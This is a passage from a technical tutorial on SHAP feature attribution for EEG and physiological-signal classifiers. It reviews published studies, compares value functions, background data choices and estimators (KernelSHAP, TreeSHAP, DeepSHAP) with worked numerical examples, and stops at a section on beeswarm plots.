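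They also tested the ranking by retraining the network on the top four pairs, which held about 72% of the attribution. Accuracy was 86.5% in the first data set and 88.7% in the second. An earlier set of eight electrodes, which left out F7 and F8 and held less than half of the attribution, had reached 84.5% and 88.4%. The new set improved accuracy by 2.0 and 0.3 percentage points, far less than the difference in attribution might suggest. A network trained without F7 and F8 can learn to use other electrodes, so the original network's attributions do not measure how accurate a retrained network will be.

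### Pixels on a map of the scalp

When a model receives EEG as an image, the features may be values that nobody measured. Salmi, Lu and Chen (2025), in *SHAP-AAD*, wanted to reduce the number of electrodes a hearing aid would need to detect which of two speakers a listener is attending to. They computed alpha power at 64 electrodes and interpolated it into a 32-by-32 image of the scalp. They trained a network on these images and used SHAP to assign a value to each of the 1,024 pixels, most of which were blends of nearby electrodes.

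The researchers then matched important pixels to electrode positions. In one participant, Fp2, on the right of the forehead, was among the highest-ranked electrodes, while its left-hand counterpart, Fp1, received zero. That zero applies only to the pixels assigned to Fp1. The electrode may still have mattered, because its alpha power also affects the surrounding pixels. A more direct design would make each electrode a player by changing its alpha power, redrawing the image and running the network again.

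A second network trained on the 32 highest-ranked electrodes reached 79.21% accuracy, against 81.06% with all 64. This shows that a network can do nearly as well with 32 electrodes as with 64. The result is weaker evidence that the ranking picks out the most useful electrodes, because Salmi and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained on 32 electrodes chosen at random.

### Cutting a signal into segments

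Grouping consecutive samples into segments reduces the number of players and gives results that a reader can relate to events in the recording. The researcher then has to decide where each segment starts and ends. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight segmentation methods.

The simplest method makes all segments the same length. Most of the others look for places where the signal changes. ClaSP tries each possible cut and trains a small classifier to tell the two sides apart. Binary segmentation cuts at the largest change and then does the same on each side, while bottom-up segmentation starts with many short pieces and merges neighbours. NNSegment looks for places where neighbouring windows have different closest matches elsewhere in the series. The study also included information-gain,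 greedy Gaussian and kernel change-point segmentation.

Papadeas and colleagues applied these methods to four classifiers, namely a random forest, a deep convolutional network (ResNet), and two faster methods (QUANT and MiniRocket). Their five data sets covered hand positions, hand acceleration, body positions during an exercise, the brightness of stars, and eye movements recorded through electrodes around the eye. Only the eye recordings are electrical signals from the body. They scored each explanation by replacing parts of the signal in order of importance and watching the model's output.

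For most combinations of data and classifier, the segmentation method made little difference. Equal-length segments did as well as the more elaborate ones or better, with no extra computation. The paper concludes that the number of segments matters more than the method, mainly because most methods produced segments of similar length. That similarity explains why the method mattered little, but the claim about number has less support because the reported experiments compare methods without varying the number of segments. The claim is still plausible, since a very long segment mixes important and unimportant activity, while very short ones bring back the heavy computation needed to explain single samples.

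The main exception was ResNet on the star data, where three methods produced very uneven segments. Those methods scored better or worse than the others depending on how the researchers corrupted the signal to test them.

Uneven segments also need an adjustment for length. Suppose a segment of 100 samples has an attribution of 0.30 and a segment of 10 samples has 0.20. If every sample simply inherits its segment's score, the samples in the long segment rank first, and their scores add up to 30 instead of 0.30. Papadeas and colleagues divide by length instead:

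$$\phi_{\text{sample}} = \frac{\phi_{\text{segment}}}{\text{number of samples in the segment}}.$$

Each sample in the long segment now gets 0.003, and each sample in the short one gets 0.020. The long segment still contributed more in total, but the short one contributed more per sample. This adjustment improved the scores in most cases, especially where segment lengths were uneven. It does not change the ranking when all segments have the same length.

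Cutting an ECG into segments of equal length can split the QRS complex, the sharp deflection produced when the ventricles contract. In *SHAPEX*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) first train a separate network to learn short waveforms that help distinguish the classes, then place segments where those waveforms occur. When a segment is missing, they join its two ends with a straight line to avoid an artificial jump in voltage.

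On ECGs with labelled QRS complexes, SHAPEX scored 0.72 out of 1 for recovering the labelled regions, and the next-best method scored 0.66. Filling missing segments with zeros instead of a line lowered SHAPEX's score only to 0.71. But the labels mark what a cardiologist would examine, so the score shows how well the explanation matches the model only if the model relies on the same regions. In a separate test on two data sets, the learned segments also beat equal-length ones. This need not contradict Papadeas and colleagues, whose methods mostly detected changes in the signal without regard to the classes. Equal-length segments are a reasonable default for ongoing EEG, but learned segments may be worth the extra training where a diagnosis depends on a recognisable waveform.

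### Blocks of time and frequency

A segment contains every rhythm present at that moment, so its attribution cannot separate alpha from beta. *STF-KernelSHAP* (Pérez-Rosero, Lopez-Boscan and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of channel, time window and frequency band as one feature. To leave features out, it computes the spectrum of each window, sets those features to zero, converts the result back into a signal and runs the model on it. The model still receives ordinary EEG, so the method works with any classifier.

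In their motor imagery data, each seven-second trial had 64 channels. Four windows and four bands gave

$$64 \times 4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$$

blocks. Treating every sample as a player would have given 57,344. The researchers estimated the attributions from 500 coalitions and limited the fit to 200 features, which leaves at least 824 blocks at zero regardless of how the model uses them. A zero on one of their maps is therefore weak evidence that a rhythm was irrelevant.

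For participant 14, whose trials the network classified well, the largest contributions came from alpha activity between 2.5 and 5 seconds, when the participant was imagining the movement. Alpha-range activity over the motor areas normally changes during imagined movement, so both the rhythm and the timing make sense. The maps for participant 12, whose trials the network classified poorly, showed no clear focus over the motor areas, but the same time window and frequency band stood out.

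The windows lasted 2, 0.5, 2.5 and 2 seconds, though, so the imagery window was the longest and five times as long as the one before it. Removing a longer window takes away more signal, which alone could give it a larger attribution. Window length cannot explain why alpha stood out from the other bands in the same window. Very short windows also limit frequency resolution. Half a second of signal can only separate frequencies that are at least about 2 Hz apart, so a theta band from 4 to 8 Hz is barely distinguishable from its neighbours.

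### Internal dimensions of a pretrained model

With a pretrained model, researchers often leave the large network unchanged and train a small classifier on its output. EEGPT, for example, can summarise an epoch as 512 numbers. Explaining the small classifier takes little compute, because the large network has to process each epoch only once. But a neurologist can't interpret an attribution to "dimension 219" until someone works out what that dimension represents.

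*E-MDD* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this translation for a model that detects depression. It correlates each of the 512 dimensions with eight familiar EEG measures, such as theta power and alpha asymmetry between the hemispheres, across 35 people. Of the 4,096 pairs, 1,140 passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons, an average of more than two measures per dimension. Dimension 219 had a correlation of 0.87 with theta power, the strongest reported, but also one of 0.64 with gamma power. Dimension 259 correlated with theta power, gamma power and alpha asymmetry.

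A high SHAP value for dimension 219 does not show that the model used theta power. The sample included both patients and healthy people, and any two quantities that differ between those groups will tend to correlate across the whole sample. A stronger test would be to change the theta activity in the recordings, run EEGPT again and see whether dimension 219 changes while the other dimensions stay roughly the same.

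In the final step, a language model turned the SHAP values and correlations into short written explanations, which scored 95.5 out of 100 for faithfulness. That score measures whether the text matches the evidence given to the language model, not whether the correlations describe what the classifier uses.

The classifier also received 20 computed measures directly, so their attributions can be interpreted directly. Adding these measures raised the number of correct diagnoses from 10 to 14 of the 17 people in the test set. The test set is small, but the result suggests that named measures can be useful alongside a pretrained model as well as easier to explain.

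### Adding up attributions or grouping the features

Readers usually want to know about regions or rhythms rather than single electrodes. An analyst can get a value for a region either by computing a value for each electrode and adding them up, or by treating the region as a single player, so that its electrodes are always known or missing together. The two methods can give different answers.

If a model outputs 1 when features A, B and C are all present and 0 otherwise, the last feature added raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit for that order. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each receives 1/3, and A and B together receive 2/3. If we instead treat A and B as one player, there are only two players. Each is last in half of the orders, so the pair receives 1/2.

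| | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, then add A and B | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A and B as one player | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The model and the prediction are the same in both rows. The same fractions result if any one of the three features is enough to produce an output of 1, because the first feature added then gets all the credit. That case resembles neighbouring electrodes that carry copies of one signal.

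Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features. They prove that adding and grouping agree when two conditions hold. The groups must be statistically independent of one another, and the model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_{\text{group 1}}) + f_2(x_{\text{group 2}}) + \dots$$

The example above breaks the second condition, because A and B matter only in combination with C. EEG data usually break the first condition, because volume conduction makes signals from different regions correlate. In simulations with a linear model, Jullum and colleagues found that the two answers differed more as the correlation between features increased.

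Grouping also reduces computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Software for tree-based models can also use groups, and *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes a version that replaces all the features in a group at once. If the individual SHAP values already exist, it is simpler to add them up within each group. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls the result a "trivial group explainer".

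The researcher still has to choose the groups. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by type or by how strongly they depend on one another, and they recommend trying several groupings because there is no standard one. For EEG, this could mean grouping electrodes by region or by how similar their signals are. *Shapley Sets* (2023) proposes a stricter rule that interacting features always receive credit jointly. In the example, A, B and C would form one group with a value of 1, and the method would not determine how much of that value belongs to A and B.

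### "The frontal channels contributed 40%"

In the motor imagery study, for example, F7, F8, F3 and F4 together accounted for 39.6% of the absolute attribution, so someone summarizing the result might well write that the frontal channels contributed 40%. Most readers would take this to mean that the frontal region supplied 40% of the prediction.

A channel's share of total importance doesn't show how much the channel moves the prediction, partly because the share is calculated from absolute values. If one reading at F7 raises the output by 0.03 and the next lowers it by 0.03, they add 0.06 to the channel's total, although their combined effect is zero. A channel with many opposing attributions can therefore have a large share while moving the prediction very little.

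A region's share of the credit can also depend on how many electrodes cover it. Suppose one frontal and one occipital electrode carry the same signal, and the model needs only one of them. Each receives half of the credit. If the cap instead has four frontal electrodes with that signal, and the model still needs only one electrode, each of the five receives 1/5 and the frontal total rises to 4/5, even though the brain activity is the same. If the researcher treats each region as one player, the frontal share stays at 1/2. It would still fall to 1/3 if the researcher added a third region with the same signal, so a grouped percentage is meaningful only alongside the list of groups.

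A claim about a region should be based on SHAP values computed with each region as a single player. The 16 channels in the motor imagery study could be divided into five groups (frontal, central, temporal, parietal and occipital), which would require only 32 coalitions per epoch. The study instead treated every voltage reading as a separate player, so its published figure supports a narrower claim, that readings from four of the 16 channels held 39.6% of the total absolute attribution in correctly classified trials.

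## Choosing reference data and an estimator

The rule SHAP software uses to fill in missing features determines the value function. Three rules are common, and readers cannot tell which one the researchers used if the methods section mentions only "SHAP".

### Three ways to fill in missing features

Let $x$ be the epoch to explain, $S$ the coalition of known features and $\bar S$ the missing ones. The simplest rule takes the missing values from a single reference input $x'$, called the baseline:

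$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

The baseline could be a flat signal, the average of the training data or one chosen recording.

Interventional SHAP uses a whole set of background data. It fills in the missing features from each background recording in turn and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

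The known values don't affect which recordings supply the missing ones. All the missing features come from the same recording, so they fit together, but they may not fit the known features. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values of $v$, so we get the same result whether we average over the background before or after applying it. Interventional SHAP values are therefore averages of single-baseline values, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out.

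Conditional SHAP fills in only values that are likely given the known ones:

$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If alpha power is high at O1, this rule fills in mostly high values at O2 as well.

Some papers call the interventional version "marginal" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are equivalent when all features are independent, which EEG features almost never are.

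### Crediting a feature the model ignores

A small example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the features are alpha power at two neighbouring electrodes, each scaled to follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Their correlation is 0.8. The model uses only the first electrode, so $f(x) = x_1$. Both features equal 1 in the epoch being explained, so $x = (1, 1)$.

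| Known features | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different values only in the third row. Interventional SHAP fills in $x_1$ from the background regardless of $x_2$, so the average output stays at 0. Conditional SHAP fills in $x_1$ from its distribution given $x_2$. For two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, the mean of that distribution is $\rho x_2$, which is 0.8 here.

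Averaging over the two orders gives the interventional values

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0,$$

and the conditional values

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4.$$

Conditional SHAP gives 40% of the credit to the second electrode, which the model doesn't use. If that electrode's reading were −1 instead, its SHAP value would be −0.4 and the first electrode's would be 1.4, because a low reading at the second electrode makes the high reading at the first more surprising.

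This is consistent with the null player property, which applies only to features that never change $v$. In the conditional game, learning $x_2$ changes $v$ from 0 to 0.8. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proposed a stricter requirement that a feature should receive zero if changing it never changes $f$. Interventional SHAP meets this requirement, but conditional SHAP does not.

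### The dispute over the value function

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the 0.4 as a mistake. The paper distinguishes a person's features from the numbers fed into a program. Two electrodes may pick up the same brain source, but inside the computer neither input number affects the other, and both affect only the output. To find out what an input does, we should therefore set it to its value and let the remaining inputs vary as they usually do. In causal notation, the average output is then $E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, which equals the interventional value function. Calculating it requires no knowledge of how brain signals affect one another, because the intervention is on the program's inputs.

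They also tested both versions on movement data from smartphones. In each of 1,000 runs, they fitted a linear model with three features and compared the SHAP values with $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, the feature's weight times its difference from the average. The interventional values came closer, but this result was almost guaranteed because, for a linear model, this formula gives the interventional SHAP values.

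Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, have the same problem in reverse, because they define conditional values as the true answer and count any departure from them as an error. In a simulation with ten skewed, correlated features, KernelSHAP, which computes interventional values, had a mean absolute error of 1.182, while the best of their conditional estimators had 0.199. This shows that their estimator approximates conditional values well, but not that conditional values are the ones to use.

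The better argument for conditional SHAP comes from *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020). Interventional SHAP splices features from different recordings, and the paper objects that the model then has to give outputs for combinations unlike anything in its training data. Its experiment used a constructed data set in which 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden variable, either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five features indicated the opposite value from the other fifteen. A detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation would give those five features the five largest attributions. Interventional SHAP failed to do this in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP failed much less often.

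The splicing caused this, because combining half of a "0" reading with half of a "1" reading creates a new outlier, and the detector responded to it as one. This experiment is more persuasive than the two above because the right answer follows from how Frye and colleagues generated the data. The interventional choice does correctly describe how the detector responds to spliced inputs, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know why one particular recording is unusual.

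Frye and colleagues also showed that a model's dependence on a feature may not show up in its interventional values. They retrained an income classifier until the interventional value for sex was zero. It still made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, because other features contained the same information. The two classifiers had similar conditional values.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They used loan applications as an example of wanting to explain one particular model. Each simulated applicant set features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional rankings, because conditional rankings sometimes gave importance to features the model did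 not use.

Their other case was a search for genes that influence the response to a cancer drug, where the model is useful only for finding those genes. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP because it also gave credit to the dropped ones.

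They then replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features. Interventional SHAP on this model worked about as well as conditional SHAP on the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. Researchers who want credit spread over correlated features can therefore often get it faster by changing the model than by changing the value function.

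*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither choice is satisfactory. Its example against the interventional version is a model with three features, where the third is the product of the other two. Splicing almost always breaks that relation. EEG tables often have the same structure, for example when they list theta power, alpha power and their ratio. A spliced epoch could have a theta power of 10, an alpha power of 5 and a theta/alpha ratio of 0.5 instead of 2.

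Kumar and colleagues criticize the conditional version by showing that adding a copy of a feature changes every feature's credit. Suppose the example above had a third electrode whose value always equals the second's. The model still uses only the first electrode, but that electrode's conditional value drops from 0.60 to 0.47. The other two receive 0.27 each, so together they now get more credit than the only electrode the model uses.

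Conditional values are also hard to compute. With continuous features, almost no recording matches the known values exactly, so researchers need a second model to predict the missing features from the known ones. That model's errors pass into the explanation. Sundararajan and Najmi found conditional SHAP highly sensitive to sparse data. Causal versions of Shapley values avoid some of these difficulties but require a diagram of which features cause which.

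Some objections apply to both versions. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For the inputs 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions of true-or-false inputs, a feature that appears in no minimal rule for the prediction can have a larger Shapley value than one that does.

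For most physiological-signal studies, Chen, Janizek and colleagues offer the most useful guidance. A researcher who wants to know which inputs a trained model uses should choose interventional SHAP, because it never assigns importance to an input the model doesn't use. The objection that it can evaluate the model on impossible inputs still applies, and matters most when the features are strongly correlated and the model is a neural network.

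### Neighbouring electrodes

Scalp EEG meets both conditions. Volume conduction makes the signals at neighbouring electrodes resemble the noisy readings in Frye and colleagues' experiment. Splicing can combine one person's C3 signal with another's Cz signal. Some of these combinations could not come from any real head, and a network's response to them may be arbitrary.

One example is a model that subtracts one electrode from its neighbour, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, as clinicians do when they read a bipolar recording. With the same correlation of 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.63 in real epochs, but 1.41 when the two values come from unrelated epochs. For the epoch $(1, 1)$, whose difference is an ordinary 0, interventional SHAP gives $(1, -1)$ and conditional SHAP gives $(0.2, -0.2)$. The interventional values correctly describe the weights in the formula, but they make an ordinary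 epoch look as if two strong effects had cancelled out.

If the model averages the electrodes, $f(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$, both versions give $(0.5, 0.5)$. They differ most when the model relies on one of two similar electrodes or on the contrast between them.

The choice of version also depends on the question. If an engineer wants to know whether a broken second electrode would change the output of $f(x) = x_1$, the interventional version is right, because it gives no credit to an electrode the model doesn't use. The conditional version is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which electrodes carry information about the output, since the second electrode predicts that output quite well. Neither version shows where in the brain the signal originates.

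Treating neighbouring electrodes as one player reduces the conflict, because the software no longer combines C3 from one recording with Cz from another. Some correlation between groups remains, so unrealistic combinations may still occur at the borders. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest going further and rebuilding the model on underlying independent factors. For EEG, that could mean first separating the channels into estimated sources, although the separation is only approximate.

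### Background data as a comparison group

With interventional SHAP, the attributions for an epoch sum to the difference between the model's output for that epoch and its average output for the background data. Changing the background changes that difference. For example, if a linear model has a weight of 0.02 on alpha power and the epoch has an alpha power of 30, the attribution for alpha power is 0.02 times the difference between 30 and the mean alpha power in the background data.

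| Background data | Mean alpha power | SHAP value of alpha | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 40 | −0.20 | Why does the output differ from the average for healthy people? |
| All patients | 20 | +0.20 | Why does it differ from the average for patients? |
| Same person at rest | 30 | 0 | Why does it differ from this person's resting output? |

Alpha power lowers the output, raises it or has no effect, depending on the comparison, and all three values are correct. A clinician comparing a patient with healthy people would want the first row. In a motor imagery study, a resting recording from the same person may be the better background, because it removes that person's usual alpha level from the comparison. This changes only the explanation, so a model that recognises people by their alpha power will still do so.

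In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) used a network to predict death within 15 years based on health survey data, and explained its output for a 74-year-old man. Age and sex had large attributions when the background data came from the general population. When the background data came from other older men, sex no longer contributed, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. They recommend grouping people by traits such as age and sex and using the group closest to the person as background.

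An age-matched background gives a clinician a sensible comparison, but it can mislead someone checking the model for confounding. In the CAP Sleep Database study, it would probably have shrunk the attributions of features that track age, making the same model appear to rely more on disease markers.

A single baseline is riskier still, because zero can be an arbitrary value. Chen, Covert and colleagues describe a linear model that receives gender as 0 or 1. With an all-zero baseline, being male has an attribution of zero under one coding and −10 under the other. Chen, Lundberg and Lee found that an all-black baseline image gave black pixels almost no credit, however important they were. Similarly, if the baseline for an EEG model is a flat signal at zero volts, any sample with a voltage of zero gets an attribution of zero. Averaging many raw epochs doesn't solve the problem, because waves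 with different timing cancel and leave a nearly flat line.

### Balanced background data

Seizures and deaths are rare, so a random background consists mostly of cases without them. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, tested whether this matters. They trained a network on 21 measurements from intensive-care patients, of whom 8.8% died in hospital, and computed SHAP values with two backgrounds, one with the same death rate and one in which half the patients had died.

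With the balanced background, heart rate, lactate and systolic blood pressure moved up in the ranking, while creatinine, haemoglobin and temperature moved down. Blood urea nitrogen, age and oxygen saturation stayed roughly where they were. The researchers had also marked 14 dots in the original beeswarm plot that went against the general trend for their feature, and 11 of these disappeared. When they balanced the explained patients as well, two more disappeared. Networks trained on only the top features from this ranking generally predicted better than networks trained on the top features from the original one.

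Liu and colleagues conclude that balancing removes noise. Their prediction test supports balancing as a way to select features, at least for this network, but it is weaker evidence that the original SHAP values were wrong. A background with 50% deaths changes the comparison, so we should expect feature ranks to change. Even in a linear model, a new background shifts every dot for a feature by the same amount, which can change the feature's mean absolute SHAP value although the weights stay the same. An odd dot may also reflect a real interaction between features, so a tidier plot doesn't prove that the dot was an error.

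A balanced background makes sense when the question is how seizure and non-seizure epochs differ. For a question about ordinary monitoring, the background should contain seizures at their usual rate. Balancing the explained cases is a separate decision, because it changes which attributions enter the global average.

Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend a random sample if the background is large, and cluster centres or similar representatives if it has to be small. With EEG, 100 randomly chosen epochs may include 30 from the same long recording, so it is safer to choose people first and then take a few epochs from each.

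### Probability or log-odds

Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event occurs and the probability that it doesn't, and then convert the score to a probability. SHAP can explain either the score or the probability. Because the conversion is nonlinear, rescaling one set of attributions does not generally produce the other.

Suppose a seizure detector starts at log-odds of −4, feature A adds 4 and feature B adds 2, with no interaction between them.

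| Known features | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
| A only | 0 | 0.500 |
| B only | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 |

A's attribution is twice B's in log-odds (4 versus 2) but more than two and a half times B's in probability (0.62 versus 0.24). B adds 0.10 to the probability if it comes before A and 0.38 if it comes after. The features therefore appear to interact on the probability scale, even though their effects add up in log-odds.

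Whether SHAP explains log-odds or probabilities can also change the global ranking of features. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, but increasing them from 4 to 5 raises it by only 0.01. A feature that acts mainly in epochs where the predicted probability is already near 0 or 1 will therefore rank lower on the probability scale.

Aas and colleagues call the choice between explaining probabilities and explaining log-odds more practical than mathematical. Probabilities are easier to understand, but adding up some of the attributions can give a number below 0 or above 1. Log-odds avoid this problem, but few readers find them intuitive. Researchers can easily make this choice by accident, because software often explains boosted trees in log-odds and other classifiers in probabilities. They should not compare the sizes of SHAP values from studies that used different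 scales.

SHAP can also explain the model's error. Chen, Lundberg and Lee converted body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of their test data. The ordinary attributions looked much the same, but attributions for the error revealed the problem among people who had died. A similar check might reveal that a hospital stores EEG in different units.

### Exact SHAP values for linear models

After choosing a value function, a background and an output scale, the researcher calculates the SHAP values. This is easy for linear models. The formula for independent features multiplies a feature's weight by its value minus its background mean. For interventional SHAP, this formula is exact even when the features are correlated, because a feature changes the average output by the same amount whichever coalition it joins. The result is the same as using the background mean as a single baseline. The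 formula also works for logistic regression if the output is in log-odds.

Conditional SHAP for a linear model is harder. Chen, Janizek and colleagues derived a method that assumes normally distributed features. It requires one very large calculation for the model, after which explaining each new prediction takes little time.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP only needs to run the model and record the output. For each epoch it takes four steps:

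1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, fill in the missing features from every background recording, run the model and average the outputs. This gives an estimate of $v(S)$.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are in $S$.
4. Read the SHAP values off the regression coefficients.

The regression finds the numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ that make

$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr]^2$$

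as small as possible, subject to the condition that the attributions add up to the full difference in output. Each coalition has the weight

$$k(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

These weights make the solution equal to the Shapley values when the sum includes every coalition. They are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 16 channels, a coalition of one channel has about 3,400 times the weight of a coalition of eight.

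The seizure example from the background section shows that this works. The output was 0.20 with no features, 0.50 with A alone, 0.40 with B alone and 0.90 with both. The coalitions {A} and {B} have equal weight, so the regression minimises $(0.30 - \phi_A)^2 + (0.20 - \phi_B)^2$ while keeping $\phi_A + \phi_B = 0.70$. The solution is $\phi_A = 0.40$ and $\phi_B = 0.30$, the same values as in the background section.

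With many features, the software uses only a sample of the coalitions, so individual SHAP values depend on which coalitions it draws. Even with sampling, explaining one epoch with 1,000 coalitions and 100 background epochs requires 100,000 model runs.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a conditional expectation, but their KernelSHAP estimator fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, which gives interventional values. They presented this as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the interventional values are the right quantity and warn against replacing them with closer estimates of the conditional expectation. Aas and colleagues made that change, keeping KernelSHAP's regression but sampling the missing features from an estimated conditional distribution.

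### TreeSHAP

SHAP values can be calculated faster for random forests and boosted trees. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether alpha power is above 12, and each path ends in a leaf with a fixed output. Only the features tested on a path can affect whether an epoch reaches its leaf, so the algorithm can calculate SHAP values leaf by leaf without listing all $2^d$ coalitions. The SHAP values for a forest or boosted model are the sums or averages of its trees' values.

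One of TreeSHAP's two versions uses background data and computes interventional values exactly for that background. The only uncertainty is whether the background represents the right population.

The other version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, needs no background data. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. If 70% of training epochs went left to an output of 0.2 and 30% went right to 0.9, the result is $0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.41$. The Shapley values are exact for this rule, but the rule only roughly approximates the conditional expectation, because the weights stay at 70% and 30% even if a known feature makes the right-hand branch far more likely.

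Papers often call path-dependent TreeSHAP conditional, which is misleading. If a tree uses only $x_1$, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives $x_2$ a value of zero, however strongly the two correlate, whereas true conditional SHAP would give $x_2$ some credit. Frye and colleagues found that path-dependent values were broadly similar to interventional ones but gave extra credit to features that the trees split on early. In the ten-feature simulation by Aas and colleagues, path-dependent TreeSHAP's error against the true conditional values was 1.181, almost the same as KernelSHAP's 1.182. For an EEG study, supplying TreeSHAP with background data gives values that are easier to interpret.

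### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP is a faster method for neural networks. It runs the epoch being explained and a background epoch through the network and records how much each unit's activity differs between the two. It then works backwards from the output to the input features. At each unit, it divides the difference in output by the difference in input and uses this ratio to pass credit to the layer below. It repeats this with the other background epochs and averages the results.

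The early version compared each case with a single average input. Chen, Lundberg and Lee showed that averaging over many separate backgrounds matches interventional SHAP better, and that the result is exact if every layer is linear. But real networks have nonlinear layers. For example, a single unit might output $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ when this sum is positive and 0 otherwise. From a baseline of $(0, 0)$ to an epoch of $(2, 1)$, its output rises from 0 to 2.

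| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact single-baseline value | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |

DeepSHAP divides the rise in proportion to the changes in the inputs, 2 to 1. This split does not reflect that $x_2$ alone would not have activated the unit. In a network with many layers, such errors can cancel or build up. DeepSHAP can also give different values for two networks that compute the same function, and its values can differ from those of other methods on the same EEG network. Chen, Lundberg and Lee recommend it for finding faults and suggesting hypotheses in large models, but prefer exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

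The estimators compare as follows.

| Estimator | Value function | What is exact | What is approximate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Interventional | Every attribution | Nothing, for the given background |
| KernelSHAP | Interventional in its usual form | The sum | Individual attributions, unless it uses every coalition |
| TreeSHAP with background data | Interventional | Every attribution | Nothing, for the given background |
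| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Its own rule, based on training counts | Every attribution under that rule | The conditional expectation |
| DeepSHAP | Interventional | The sum | Individual attributions in non-linear networks |

### The additivity check

Every method in the table should satisfy the efficiency property:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{d}\phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

$E[f(X)]$ is the model's average output over the background data, except in path-dependent TreeSHAP, which computes the average from the training-sample counts stored in the trees. Researchers can use a few lines of code to check that this average and the SHAP values add up to the model's output for every explained epoch.

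When the check fails, the cause is usually a practical mistake, such as comparing log-odds with a probability, loading a different version of the model, or using the average from the wrong background. With DeepSHAP, the cause may be a type of layer that the software does not handle correctly.

A passed check is much weaker evidence. In the two-electrode example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ both add up to 1, so the check cannot show which value function the software used. DeepSHAP's 1.33 and 0.67 add up to the right total although both are wrong. KernelSHAP forces its attributions to have the right sum, so it passes even with far too few coalitions. Swapping the labels of two channels also leaves the sum unchanged. A program that ignored the model's structure and gave each of 80 features one-eightieth of the difference would always pass.

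An exact calculation on a smaller version of the problem is a better check on the estimator. For instance, a researcher who groups 16 channels into five regions can easily compute the regions' exact interventional values for a few dozen epochs. KernelSHAP should give the same values when run on the same five regions with the same background and output scale.

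## Reading a beeswarm plot

Explaining 150 EEG segments, each with nine features, produces 1,350 SHAP values. A bar chart of global importance reduces these to nine averages, while a beeswarm plot, or SHAP summary plot, shows every value.

### How the plot is built

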